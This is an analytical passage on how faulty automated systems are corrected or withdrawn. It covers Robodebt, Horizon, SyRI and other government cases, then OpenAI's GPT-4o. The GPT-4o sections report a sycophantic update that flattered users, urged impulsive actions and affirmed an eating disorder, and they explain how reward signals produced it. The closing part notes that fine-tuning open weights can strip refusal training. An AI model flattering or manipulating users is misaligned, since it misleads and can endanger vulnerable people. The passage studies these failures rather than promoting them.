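Even the first result would not settle the matter, because critics don't choose their targets at random. Suppose governments eventually cancel half of all bad systems and 2 per cent of good ones, whether or not anyone criticises them. If 50 of the 100 criticised systems are bad, governments will cancel 25 of those and one good one, 26 in all. If only 35 of the 900 uncriticised systems are bad, governments will cancel about 18 of those and 17 good ones, 35 in all. These are the same rates as before, 26 and 3.9 per cent, but here they differ only because critics recognised bad systems.

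*The Fall of an Algorithm* includes 16 systems that stayed in use, so it allows some comparison between campaigns that succeeded and campaigns that hadn't yet. All 40 systems faced a campaign, so the study can't show what happens without one. The researchers also preferred cases with plenty of public documentation, which probably favours loud campaigns over quiet ones.

The two studies confirm each other less than they might appear to, because at least five cases appear in both, including PredPol, the Pittsburgh pilot and the Dutch welfare fraud system SyRI. Both also reflect the period they cover. Redden and colleagues stopped collecting in September 2020, during a wave of opposition to facial recognition, which accounts for 17 of their 61 cases. Johnson and colleagues reviewed incidents posted before January 2024 and warn that their six phases may not describe newer generative systems.

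The selection problem could hide the influence of critics as well as exaggerate it. If a caseworker persuades a manager to drop a faulty program before any journalist hears about it, the case may never enter a study that depends on public reports. Such studies are therefore likely to understate the influence of users inside an organisation and of groups whose objections stopped an office from buying a system.

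The American Federation of Teachers took part in a lawsuit against the Houston school district over EVAAS, software that rated teachers by their students' test scores, and the settlement ended that use. The union's part in the withdrawal is fairly clear. Following one case closely can provide this sort of evidence, but it can't produce a general rate. For that, researchers would have to start with a complete list of systems in use, perhaps from a public register, and also follow the ones nobody complained about.

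### What practitioners report

Chappidi and Singh found that ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 withdrawals in the incident database. Complaints and other feedback from the people involved contributed to 45 or 48 (the paper gives both figures), and a shortage of money, skills or other resources to only 4. They also surveyed people who build, buy or oversee AI systems, and the responses gave a very different picture of why projects end.

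In the survey, 28 practitioners described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned. Technical problems during development, such as poor data or weak results, played a part in 11 cases, organisational problems in 8, a lack of resources in 6 and ethical concerns in 3. Feedback from users, clients or others contributed in 6, so outside opinion mattered in about half the cases in both sources.

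The two sources differ partly because they can capture different information. An incident database collects reports of harm, so the withdrawals in it will nearly always involve harm. Reporters also can't easily see a company's budget. When Stanford took down its language model Alpaca, critics had complained about misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh found that the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. Both reasons may have been true, and which one a researcher records as the cause depends largely on whom they ask.

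The timing also differed, because most of the 12 systems were never deployed. They had no subjects to complain and no journalists investigating them, so the survey is better evidence about why projects fail early than about why organisations switch off systems they already use. It is also very small, and the practitioners volunteered to take part.

Respondents often expected the projects to return. One said the organisation might try again with "better employee bandwidth", and others had found it cheaper or easier to buy a similar tool elsewhere. An office that drops a system for lack of staff can bring it back once it has enough staff or a supplier.

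The practitioners also described five systems they thought their organisations should have stopped but didn't. Most respondents knew of no formal process for deciding whether to go ahead with a system. In one of the five cases, a practitioner warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might produce details that weren't in the leases. The client wanted an AI product anyway, and the work continued.

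## Case reports from public services

In 2015 the Australian government approved the scheme now known as Robodebt, despite a warning from someone who understood it. The scheme claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. Judges and a public inquiry have since established, in more detail than for most automated systems, who knew about the fault, who could have acted on it and what the victims got back.

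### How Robodebt produced false debts

Some Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt took tax office income figures that covered longer periods and spread them evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging. If the averaged income was higher than what the person had reported, the Department of Human Services asked for an explanation. It then claimed a debt from anyone who couldn't provide enough evidence.

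Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. She correctly reports that she now earns nothing. Her income for the year is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she appears to have received A$500 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed it. The department would demand A$6,500 that she does not owe.

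In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, an average of about A$4,070 a person. The department collected A$751 million from about 381,000 people, taking it from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. In the court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy wrote that the flaw should have been obvious to senior officials and the minister, because many people on benefits have casual or irregular work.

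### Four years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be lawful, because the law required officials to consider a person's actual fortnightly income. The 2026 judgment quotes a Royal Commission's account of what happened next. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no change was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

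People who received the debt notices objected next. Some appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and in numerous cases it rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The tribunal had the authority to correct the fault only for the people who appealed, and the department kept using averaging for everyone else.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address unheeded warnings. It recommended that the welfare agency bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish decisions that affect social security policy. It also recommended that managers respond to feedback from front-line staff, and that the government consult advocacy groups before changing the benefits system.

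The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA. Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt* lists the official responses. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, recommended improvements in April 2017. Two months later, a Senate committee questioned the scheme's legality and recommended putting it on hold. Neither the ombudsman nor the committee could order the department to act.

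Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then went to court for people with Robodebts. It began a case for Madeleine Masterton in February 2019 and later represented Deanna Amato, whose case established that the method was unlawful. The law firm Gordon Legal started a class action on 19 November 2019. The government announced that month it would stop basing debts on averaging alone.

The department and its ministers could have made that decision at any time. They made it four years and four months after the scheme began in July 2015, almost three years after the end of 2016, and nine months after Masterton's court challenge. Other accounts date the scheme from a pilot in April 2015 or from the public launch of its online version in 2016, so published figures for its duration range from about three years to more than four and a half.

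The order of events suggests that litigation succeeded where earlier criticism had failed. The government's own lawyers had found the legal problem before the lawsuits, but officials had set aside advice, tribunal decisions and a Senate report. They could not do the same with a court ruling, which the lawsuits threatened to produce.

### Refunds and compensation

The government repaid the A$751 million it had collected and cancelled other debts. In June 2021, the Federal Court also approved a class action settlement of about A$112 million. Justice Murphy thought there was little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and described the choice of explanations as one between a conspiracy and a "stuff-up".

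The Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which had been unavailable to the claimants' lawyers in 2021. In September 2024, two members of the class action used this evidence to seek an appeal against the settlement. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and harmful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

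The government agreed to a new settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation on top of the original A$112 million. Legal and administrative costs bring the new settlement's total to as much as A$548.5 million. The budget package that included Robodebt was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

People whose money the department took for a Robodebt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Most of those who never repaid anything can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead make an individual claim, which can include up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. Justice Beach wrote that no amount of money could be adequate for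 the suffering the scheme caused.

Only people who registered by 15 May 2026 can receive a payment, apart from a few late exceptions. Any money left over goes back to the government. The company that helped fund the litigation receives A$35 million of the compensation.

According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments are expected to start in mid-2028. If those dates hold, undoing the harm will have taken at least eight and a half years after the scheme stopped, about twice as long as the scheme ran. In Bergen's ranking, the refunds count as reconstruction, while money for an illness or a death counts only as compensation.

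### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for some people's home care. Arkansas introduced an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of care each person would get. One recipient wrote to the state asking officials to turn it off and return to assessments by people. According to Johnson and colleagues, nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen.

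Common Dreams (2025) published an account of the case by a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, who says that about 4,000 of the programme's 8,000 members faced cuts. Legal Aid sued in state and federal courts, helped disabled and elderly people organise, and gave information to journalists. A court threw out the algorithm, and the state legislature then told officials to get rid of it. The process took about three years.

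That account comes from the winning side, but Johnson and colleagues also credit affected people, legal advocates and the press. People receiving care could describe what the cuts did to them, lawyers could force the state to answer, and a court and a legislature had the authority to end the system. Money from the eventual settlement could not restore the hours of care people had missed.

Idaho's health department cut payments to adults with developmental disabilities, using a new tool to set their budgets. According to the ACLU of Idaho's page on its lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the department called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets". An ACLU lawyer recalled that a judge ordered the state to disclose its formula within a couple of weeks of the group filing the case. Experts could then examine both the formula and its data. The case began in January 2012, and almost 14 years later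 it still had not produced a satisfactory replacement for the tool.

The court also ordered the state to stop the cuts. That order restored about $30 million a year in assistance to about 4,000 people, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. The average was about $7,500 per person, although some people had faced much larger cuts.

The case took about 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 in expert fees. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the total would be about $640,000, or about 2 per cent of the assistance restored in a single year. But that is 32 times what someone facing a $20,000 cut stood to lose that year, so no individual could sensibly have paid for the case. Mancur Olson's theory predicts this problem, and here a standing organisation with its own lawyers solved it.

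### Why Idaho could not replace its tool

On 28 March 2016, the US District Court for the District of Idaho ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the budget tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated people's right to due process. The state agreed to replace it, and both sides hoped to have a new tool in place by 2019. When that did not happen, the court set a deadline of June 2022. The state had to pay $115,380 in lawyers' fees for the dispute over that deadline alone.

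*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, explains why the state missed this deadline too. Idaho had chosen an assessment called the SIS-A. Shortly before the planned launch, the federal Medicaid agency told the state to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time, a condition tied to extra pandemic funding. Idaho postponed the launch instead, without asking the court for more time. Meanwhile, the plaintiffs wanted people to be able to see the SIS-A's user manual. The publisher refused, and it stopped working with Idaho after the court ruled for the plaintiffs. The state had to start again with another product.

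In March 2025, the judge held the department in contempt for failing to take every reasonable step, while acknowledging its serious efforts. A court-appointed expert was already helping to choose a replacement. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) shows that the state was still choosing a replacement in September.

The old tool did less damage during these years than it might have, because people could return to their earlier budgets if those were higher. In Bergen's terms, this was containment, but it covered only the payments. The state had no fallback for assessing new cases.

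Experts for the plaintiffs could find what was wrong with the old tool because its formula had been disclosed. But when the plaintiffs demanded to see the manual for its replacement, the SIS-A, the publisher withdrew, which delayed the change. The plaintiffs had good reason to refuse another secret assessment. If the state had required public access when it first chose a supplier, it could have had this argument before building its plans around the SIS-A.

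### SyRI and the exam grades

Dutch agencies used a system called SyRI to combine government records and select people to investigate for possible welfare fraud. In 2018 a coalition of rights groups, later joined by the trade union federation FNV, sued the Dutch state. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was too opaque for anyone to check properly. The government did not appeal.

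Redden and colleagues date SyRI from 2014 to 2020, but the court ruled within two years of the lawsuit. The coalition could challenge the law that authorised the system, without having to find a wrongly accused person and prove what the software had done to them. This mattered because people did not necessarily know that SyRI had selected them. Because the case was about the law and not about any one person's treatment, the ruling stopped the system but did not settle what the state owed to anyone it had investigated.

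SyRI is easy to confuse with the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which involved a different agency and different software. In that affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The SyRI judgment did not cause the resignation or provide compensation for those parents.

The quickest reversal concerned exam grades in England. The government cancelled exams in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. When A-level results came out on Thursday 13 August, the algorithm had lowered almost 40 per cent of the teachers' grades. Students protested, and on Monday 17 August the government and Ofqual dropped the algorithm. Students received their teachers' grade, or the algorithm's grade if it was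 higher.

Schools had already submitted the teachers' grades, so officials had a complete set of grades to use instead. Without them, the most likely options would have been another calculation or delayed exams, and either would have taken much longer than a weekend. The students also all received their results on the same morning, whereas people in Australia received Robodebts separately over several years, and many would have assumed that only their own case was wrong.

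Even four days caused harm, because universities had already begun to fill their places. Ministers could restore students' grades faster than universities could add places to full courses.

### Horizon outlasted the proof

The British Post Office kept using its Horizon accounting software for years after the software was proven faulty. It began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. The software sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office held the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran many branches, responsible for the supposed losses. More than 900 of them were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data, most of which the Post Office itself brought.

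Sub-postmasters noticed the errors in the Post Office's Horizon software early because they used it every day and had to pay when it was wrong. But each could see only one branch, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else had such problems. In 2009, Alan Bates and others formed a campaign group, and 555 people eventually sued. In December 2019, the High Court found that errors in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls.

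The Post Office settled that lawsuit for £57.75 million, but after legal and funding costs only about £12 million was left for the claimants. A public inquiry and much larger compensation schemes followed, and by mid-2025 the schemes had paid out more than £1 billion. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of convictions without requiring individual appeals.

The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025. The judge had found the latest version much more reliable than earlier ones, but the Post Office had also struggled to replace the system. Thousands of branches needed accounting software every day, and an attempt to build a new system had run into long delays and rising costs.

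In most of the other cases, the authorities stopped a system and then argued about what they owed. In Britain, they did much of the work of reversing Horizon's effects while the system was still running. This does little to reassure sub-postmasters, who still have to balance their books on it every evening.

### Smart Check and BOSCO

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid a scandal of this kind when it developed Smart Check, a model for identifying welfare applications that needed closer investigation. The city tested the model for bias and adjusted it when the tests found some. It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, but the council opposed the model altogether.

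The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023. The model did not perform well enough to justify its use, and its errors again affected some groups more than others, though not the same groups as before. The city was able to drop it by the end of the year because officials had not yet reorganised the office around the model, and caseworkers were still there to do the work.

The city continued despite the council's objections before the pilot, but officials accepted the poor results as a reason for their decision. The council may still have made them more willing to admit failure, or helped to ensure that they tested the model so carefully. The city's decision would look the same whether or not the council had these effects, so how much the objections mattered can't be determined from the decision.

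It can take years just to get access to examine an automated system, as happened with BOSCO in Spain. Electricity companies use this government program to decide which customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a group that campaigns for open government, found that the program was refusing some people who were entitled to the discount. In 2018 Civio asked for the source code, and the government refused, later citing intellectual property and security. Civio lost twice in court before the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in September 2025.

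The victory gave Civio a right to see the code, but it did not end BOSCO or give anyone a missing discount. In Idaho, a judge ordered the state to disclose its formula within weeks, although the state had also claimed it was a secret. The plaintiffs there had lost benefits and were entitled to know why, whereas Civio was requesting information on behalf of the public. Groups that can find an affected person to represent may therefore get evidence much sooner.

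### Takaful survived by changing

In Jordan, Human Rights Watch criticised the algorithm behind Takaful, a cash aid programme partly financed by the World Bank. The group reported in 2023 that the algorithm ranked households using 57 indicators, including car ownership and electricity use. A family might need an old car to fetch water, for example, yet appear less poor because of it.

Takaful was still in use in 2024, and a partial repair may have helped keep it in use. The national aid agency had limited the algorithm to choosing who received aid. Families that received aid could compare payments with their neighbours, so they could easily notice arbitrary amounts and complain about them. Families that received nothing had less to compare. The agency therefore removed a visible fault but kept the part of the algorithm that was harder for people to challenge. Bergen's work on nuclear waste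 raised the same possibility, that a useful repair can reduce the pressure to consider an alternative.

### The cases compared

| System | Who noticed | Who could stop it | Time to stop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Government lawyers, then recipients | The department and ministers | 4 years 4 months from launch | Refunds, and compensation payments into 2028 |
| RUGS, Arkansas | People receiving care | State officials, courts and legislature | About 3 years | A settlement paid by the state |
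| Budget tool, Idaho | People receiving care | The health department and a court | No replacement by November 2025 | Return to earlier budgets |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Rights groups | The government and a court | Under 2 years from the lawsuit | None for individuals in the judgment |
| Exam grades, England | Students and teachers | Ministers and Ofqual | 4 days | Teachers' grades, but some university places were gone |
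| Horizon, United Kingdom | Sub-postmasters | The Post Office | Still in use in 2025 | Overturned convictions and over £1 billion |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Participation Council and the city's own testers | The city | Months from the start of the pilot | Caseworkers kept their role |
| BOSCO, Spain | Civio | The government | Still in use when Civio won in 2025 | Access to the source code |
| Takaful, Jordan | Recipients and Human Rights Watch | The national aid agency | Still in use in 2024 | A new way to set payments |

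In most of these cases, the people who first noticed a fault could not stop the system. The outcome depended largely on the two capacities that Tran distinguishes: the power to turn a complaint into a decision and the practical means to do without the system.

The Australian department could have stopped claiming debts based only on averages at any time, without replacing a machine or hiring thousands of people, although it would have lost the expected savings. For four years, nobody would or could make it stop. Idaho had the opposite problem after 2016, when a court with clear authority ordered a change that the state proved unable to complete. The exam grades were easy to reverse because ministers had both the authority and a finished set of alternative grades.

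A fallback therefore seems to matter most once somebody with authority wants to use it. This explains why a public interest group can win clearly in court and still wait years for a result. Before suing, such a group would do well to ask what the office would use instead of the system the day after a ruling, and perhaps to ask the judge to include that in the order.

### Mechanism and frequency

A single case can show how a correction happened if its documents record who knew what and when. The advice from late 2014 shows that someone in the Australian government had seen the legal problem with Robodebt. The Idaho court record shows that a publisher's refusal to share a manual was one reason a replacement failed, a cause that would probably never appear in a statistical comparison.

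A single case can also disprove a general rule. Horizon stayed in use after a court confirmed its faults, so such a ruling does not always end a system. The exam grades show that a government can reverse an automated decision affecting hundreds of thousands of people within days, and Smart Check shows that a city can drop a model without a lawsuit.

We can't tell from these cases how often such things happen. Six of the nine systems led to important court cases, so lawyers and campaigners are bound to feature heavily. The broader collection by Redden and colleagues has a similar bias, but it does allow a count. Of the 31 systems that governments stopped after putting them into use, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

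It is also hard to say what would have happened without the groups. Without Victoria Legal Aid, Australia might have stopped Robodebt a year later than it did, or continued it for another decade. The long record of ignored warnings makes a quick voluntary end seem unlikely, but it doesn't show when the scheme would have ended. Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing similar offices that use the same software, some with an active legal aid service nearby and some without.

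## Records of AI products and models changed or withdrawn after release

Several of the government systems kept running until a court, a minister or a legislature intervened, whereas a company that hosts an AI product can change it for every user within a day, without anyone's permission. GPT-4o, for example, was ChatGPT's default language model for about fifteen months. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI reversed a faulty update to it, removed it, restored it, and then retired it for good. Users complained about the faulty update, but many of them also fought to keep the model when OpenAI wanted to withdraw it.

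### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for them.

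OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The first repair came about three days after the first users got the update, and the previous version was fully restored after about five.

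OpenAI's rollback was quick because the company still had the earlier version and could run it on the same servers. England's exam grades were similarly easy to reverse because officials already had the teachers' grades.

It is less clear who noticed the fault first, because OpenAI mentions usage data, internal signals and user feedback but does not say which came first. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanks everyone who spoke up. Users' complaints probably helped, but OpenAI might have acted just as fast on its own data.

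Restoring the old model did not undo the effects of conversations people had already had. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them had made a serious decision because the model encouraged it, that would be 5,000 people. OpenAI published no estimate, and the true number could be much lower or higher. Neither of its two posts mentions contacting people who had received bad advice.

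### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

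Some invented scores show how training can produce a flattering model without anyone intending it. An honest answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6, if user approval counts for 20 per cent of the total, but raising that share to 40 per cent puts the flattering answer ahead by 7.2 to 6.8.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before launch, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch it measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the positive results, launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

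A larger A/B test would not have helped, because if users enjoy flattery, testing more of them only makes the misleading result more certain. Users therefore helped cause the fault as well as expose it. Some may have done both, since a person can give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and still be tired of flattery three days later.

OpenAI also hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. Users had to work out from the answers alone that the model had changed. Afterwards the company promised to announce even small changes, test for sycophancy before launches, and block launches over faults in a model's behaviour. These remedies are sensible, but the best evidence that they work would be OpenAI holding back a launch because its testers were uneasy.

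### How users got GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Existing conversations would open in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. ChatGPT's confusing menu of models had led many people to stick with an ageing default, and GPT-5 was meant to make the choice for them.

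Many users objected to the removal of GPT-4o, including in a public question-and-answer session with OpenAI staff on Reddit. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the model would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed it again. People on the free plan did not benefit. The cheapest eligible plan cost $20 a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

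OpenAI had also kept GPT-4o running in its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, so it could restore the model in ChatGPT without rebuilding anything. The users who wanted it back were also paying customers who could cancel, an option few people subject to a government system have.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines what people were objecting to, using 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August with the hashtag #keep4o. About 13 per cent of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to it. Some people had spent months learning to get good results from the model for their business, while others had named it and wrote about losing a friend.

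Lai also tested whether people who felt that OpenAI had taken away their choice were more likely to write about rights. Of the posts that mentioned any loss of choice, 27.7 per cent also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of the rest. Among posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", the share was 51.6 per cent, but there were only 31 such posts. Complaining about a lost choice is close to claiming a right to choose, so some of the association may come from how Lai defined the two categories.

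The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. The study is good evidence of why some users were angry, but not of how many were.

### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It also said that it had since used their feedback to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

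This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) reported that more than 20,000 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o. According to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and others reportedly wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank.

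There are three reasons to be careful with the figure of 0.1 per cent, which makes GPT-4o look almost unused. First, Clubic calculated that 0.1 per cent of 800 million users would be 800,000 people. Second, free users could not choose the model. If one user in twenty had a paid plan (an assumed share), 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those able to choose it. Third, campaigners said that ChatGPT had for months been automatically switching people to GPT-5, so people had to keep switching back by hand. Altman had said that usage would decide the model's future, and usage depended partly on OpenAI's own settings.

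Whether fifteen days is plenty of notice is debatable, but OpenAI gave some customers much longer. Its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives a later date for custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular task) in business and education accounts. OpenAI's published list of API shutdowns gives the notice period for a later model, GPT-5.1.

| Who lost which model | Notice |
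|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, GPT-4o, August 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT users, GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days |
| Business and education customers, GPT-4o in custom GPTs, April 2026 | 64 days |
| API customers, GPT-5.1, April 2027 | 6 months |

A company needs time to replace a model its product depends on. Some people in Lai's posts had also built their work around GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and they had just over two weeks to replace it. OpenAI then withdrew one of the replacements, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o. It had presented GPT-5.1 as an improvement based on feedback from GPT-4o users.

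Several changes since August might explain why the campaign failed. Most users had moved to newer models, which were supposed to be warmer. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits. Clubic reported several wrongful-death claims, some about people who had discussed suicide plans with GPT-4o at length. OpenAI's notice does not mention the lawsuits, so they are only a possible motive.

### What was left of GPT-4o

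OpenAI said that GPT-4o would remain available to other apps through the API after its retirement from ChatGPT, but several versions of the model had shared that name. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the API offered the ChatGPT version as "chatgpt-4o-latest" until OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement. The newest dated version was from November 2024. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring later improvements to a dated version, but it had not done so when Wu wrote.

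Anyone who tried to return to GPT-4o through the API after 17 February got an older model, whose answers could differ from those they remembered. A benefits office could create the same problem by keeping the original version of its calculator but none of the updates staff had learned to work with.

Older versions are also being withdrawn. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article on a web technology site, gives 14 January 2027 as the date OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from its API. API customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the original model, so customers who paid to adapt a model cannot keep using the result.

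### What the campaigners asked for

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by topic, reason and demand. Of these, 27,560 contained at least one explicit demand, and many contained more than one.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain itself or accept responsibility | 46% |
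| Keep or restore access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour | 21% |
| More control for users over models and changes | 20% |
| Fairer notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 4% |
| Compensation or another specific remedy | 1% |

The demand to stop altering the model's behaviour was partly a response to OpenAI switching users to a different model during some conversations. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could do this in sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In Bergen's terms this was containment, applied only where GPT-4o seemed most likely to do harm. Many campaigners saw it as a way of removing GPT-4o without admitting it.

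Hardly any of these users asked for money, and in their posts, requests for the model itself far outnumbered requests for compensation. They had lost a working method or a companion, whereas the victims of Robodebt had lost money that the government could repay.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, sorted the posts. Wu has begun checking its classifications against those of other models and one human coder on a sample of 200 posts, but so far only for the reasons people gave, not for their demands. The accounts also averaged about ten posts each, so a few very active people could have a large effect on the totals.

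Campaigners kept trying to save GPT-4o after its withdrawal, but they asked for less. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported 23,930 signatures on the main petition in October 2026, but only 472 on a newer petition for OpenAI to release the model for non-commercial research. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices in late February. By the summer, some campaigners were asking OpenAI at least to promise not to delete GPT-4o.

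### Whether attachment blocks correction

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first reactions to the model's removal in August, argues that regulators have only a limited time to control a model's behaviour before users become attached to the model. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma, because by the time people know how a chatbot affects its users, those users may resist any change.

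This argument fits the events of August 2025 well, when OpenAI reversed its decision within a day. It does not fit those of February 2026 well, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o even though users were still attached to it, some of them intensely. Their attachment delayed the withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it. Attachment might have a stronger effect on a smaller company that depended on those users for most of its income.

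GPT-4o seems to have been both useful and harmful, so the delay in withdrawing it was probably both good and bad. People who had built their work around it gained six months to find a replacement. If the claims in the lawsuits are right, other people stayed exposed to a model that could be dangerous when they were at their most vulnerable. OpenAI had acknowledged before the August removal that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

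*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, disputes the campaign's common complaint that the newer models lack empathy. It treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational judgement about what the newer models can do. That may be true of many campaigners, but it poorly describes someone whose carefully tested instructions stopped working overnight. More notice would help someone with a business to run, but it might only prolong the distress of someone saying goodbye to a companion.

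OpenAI met the same reaction again in November 2026, when it set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 and fans of that model complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). A company that replaces its models this often should expect some users to object every time, so it can't tell from the objections alone which retirements are mistakes.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

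OpenAI could do all this because it controlled every server that ran GPT-4o. A language model consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. These are stored in a data centre, not in the ChatGPT app on a user's phone. The app sends the user's text to the data centre, where the model produces an answer. When OpenAI changes the model there, every user gets the change, whether they want it or not.

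Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models run on other people's computers without the developer's help, so the developer can take down the original file but not the copies. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model when its developer discovers a serious fault. If 99 per cent of them delete it when asked, 100 people still have copies, and any of them can put the model back online.

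If the flattering version of GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version within days, but everyone running the faulty one would have had to hear about the correction, agree with it and install it. Some would probably have kept the flattering version because they preferred it.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can weaken or remove that training by fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to make this harder by removing text about biological threats from the training data, so that the model never learned it. Their models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about such threats. This was more than ten times better than earlier methods, which tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But the models could still use dangerous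 information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

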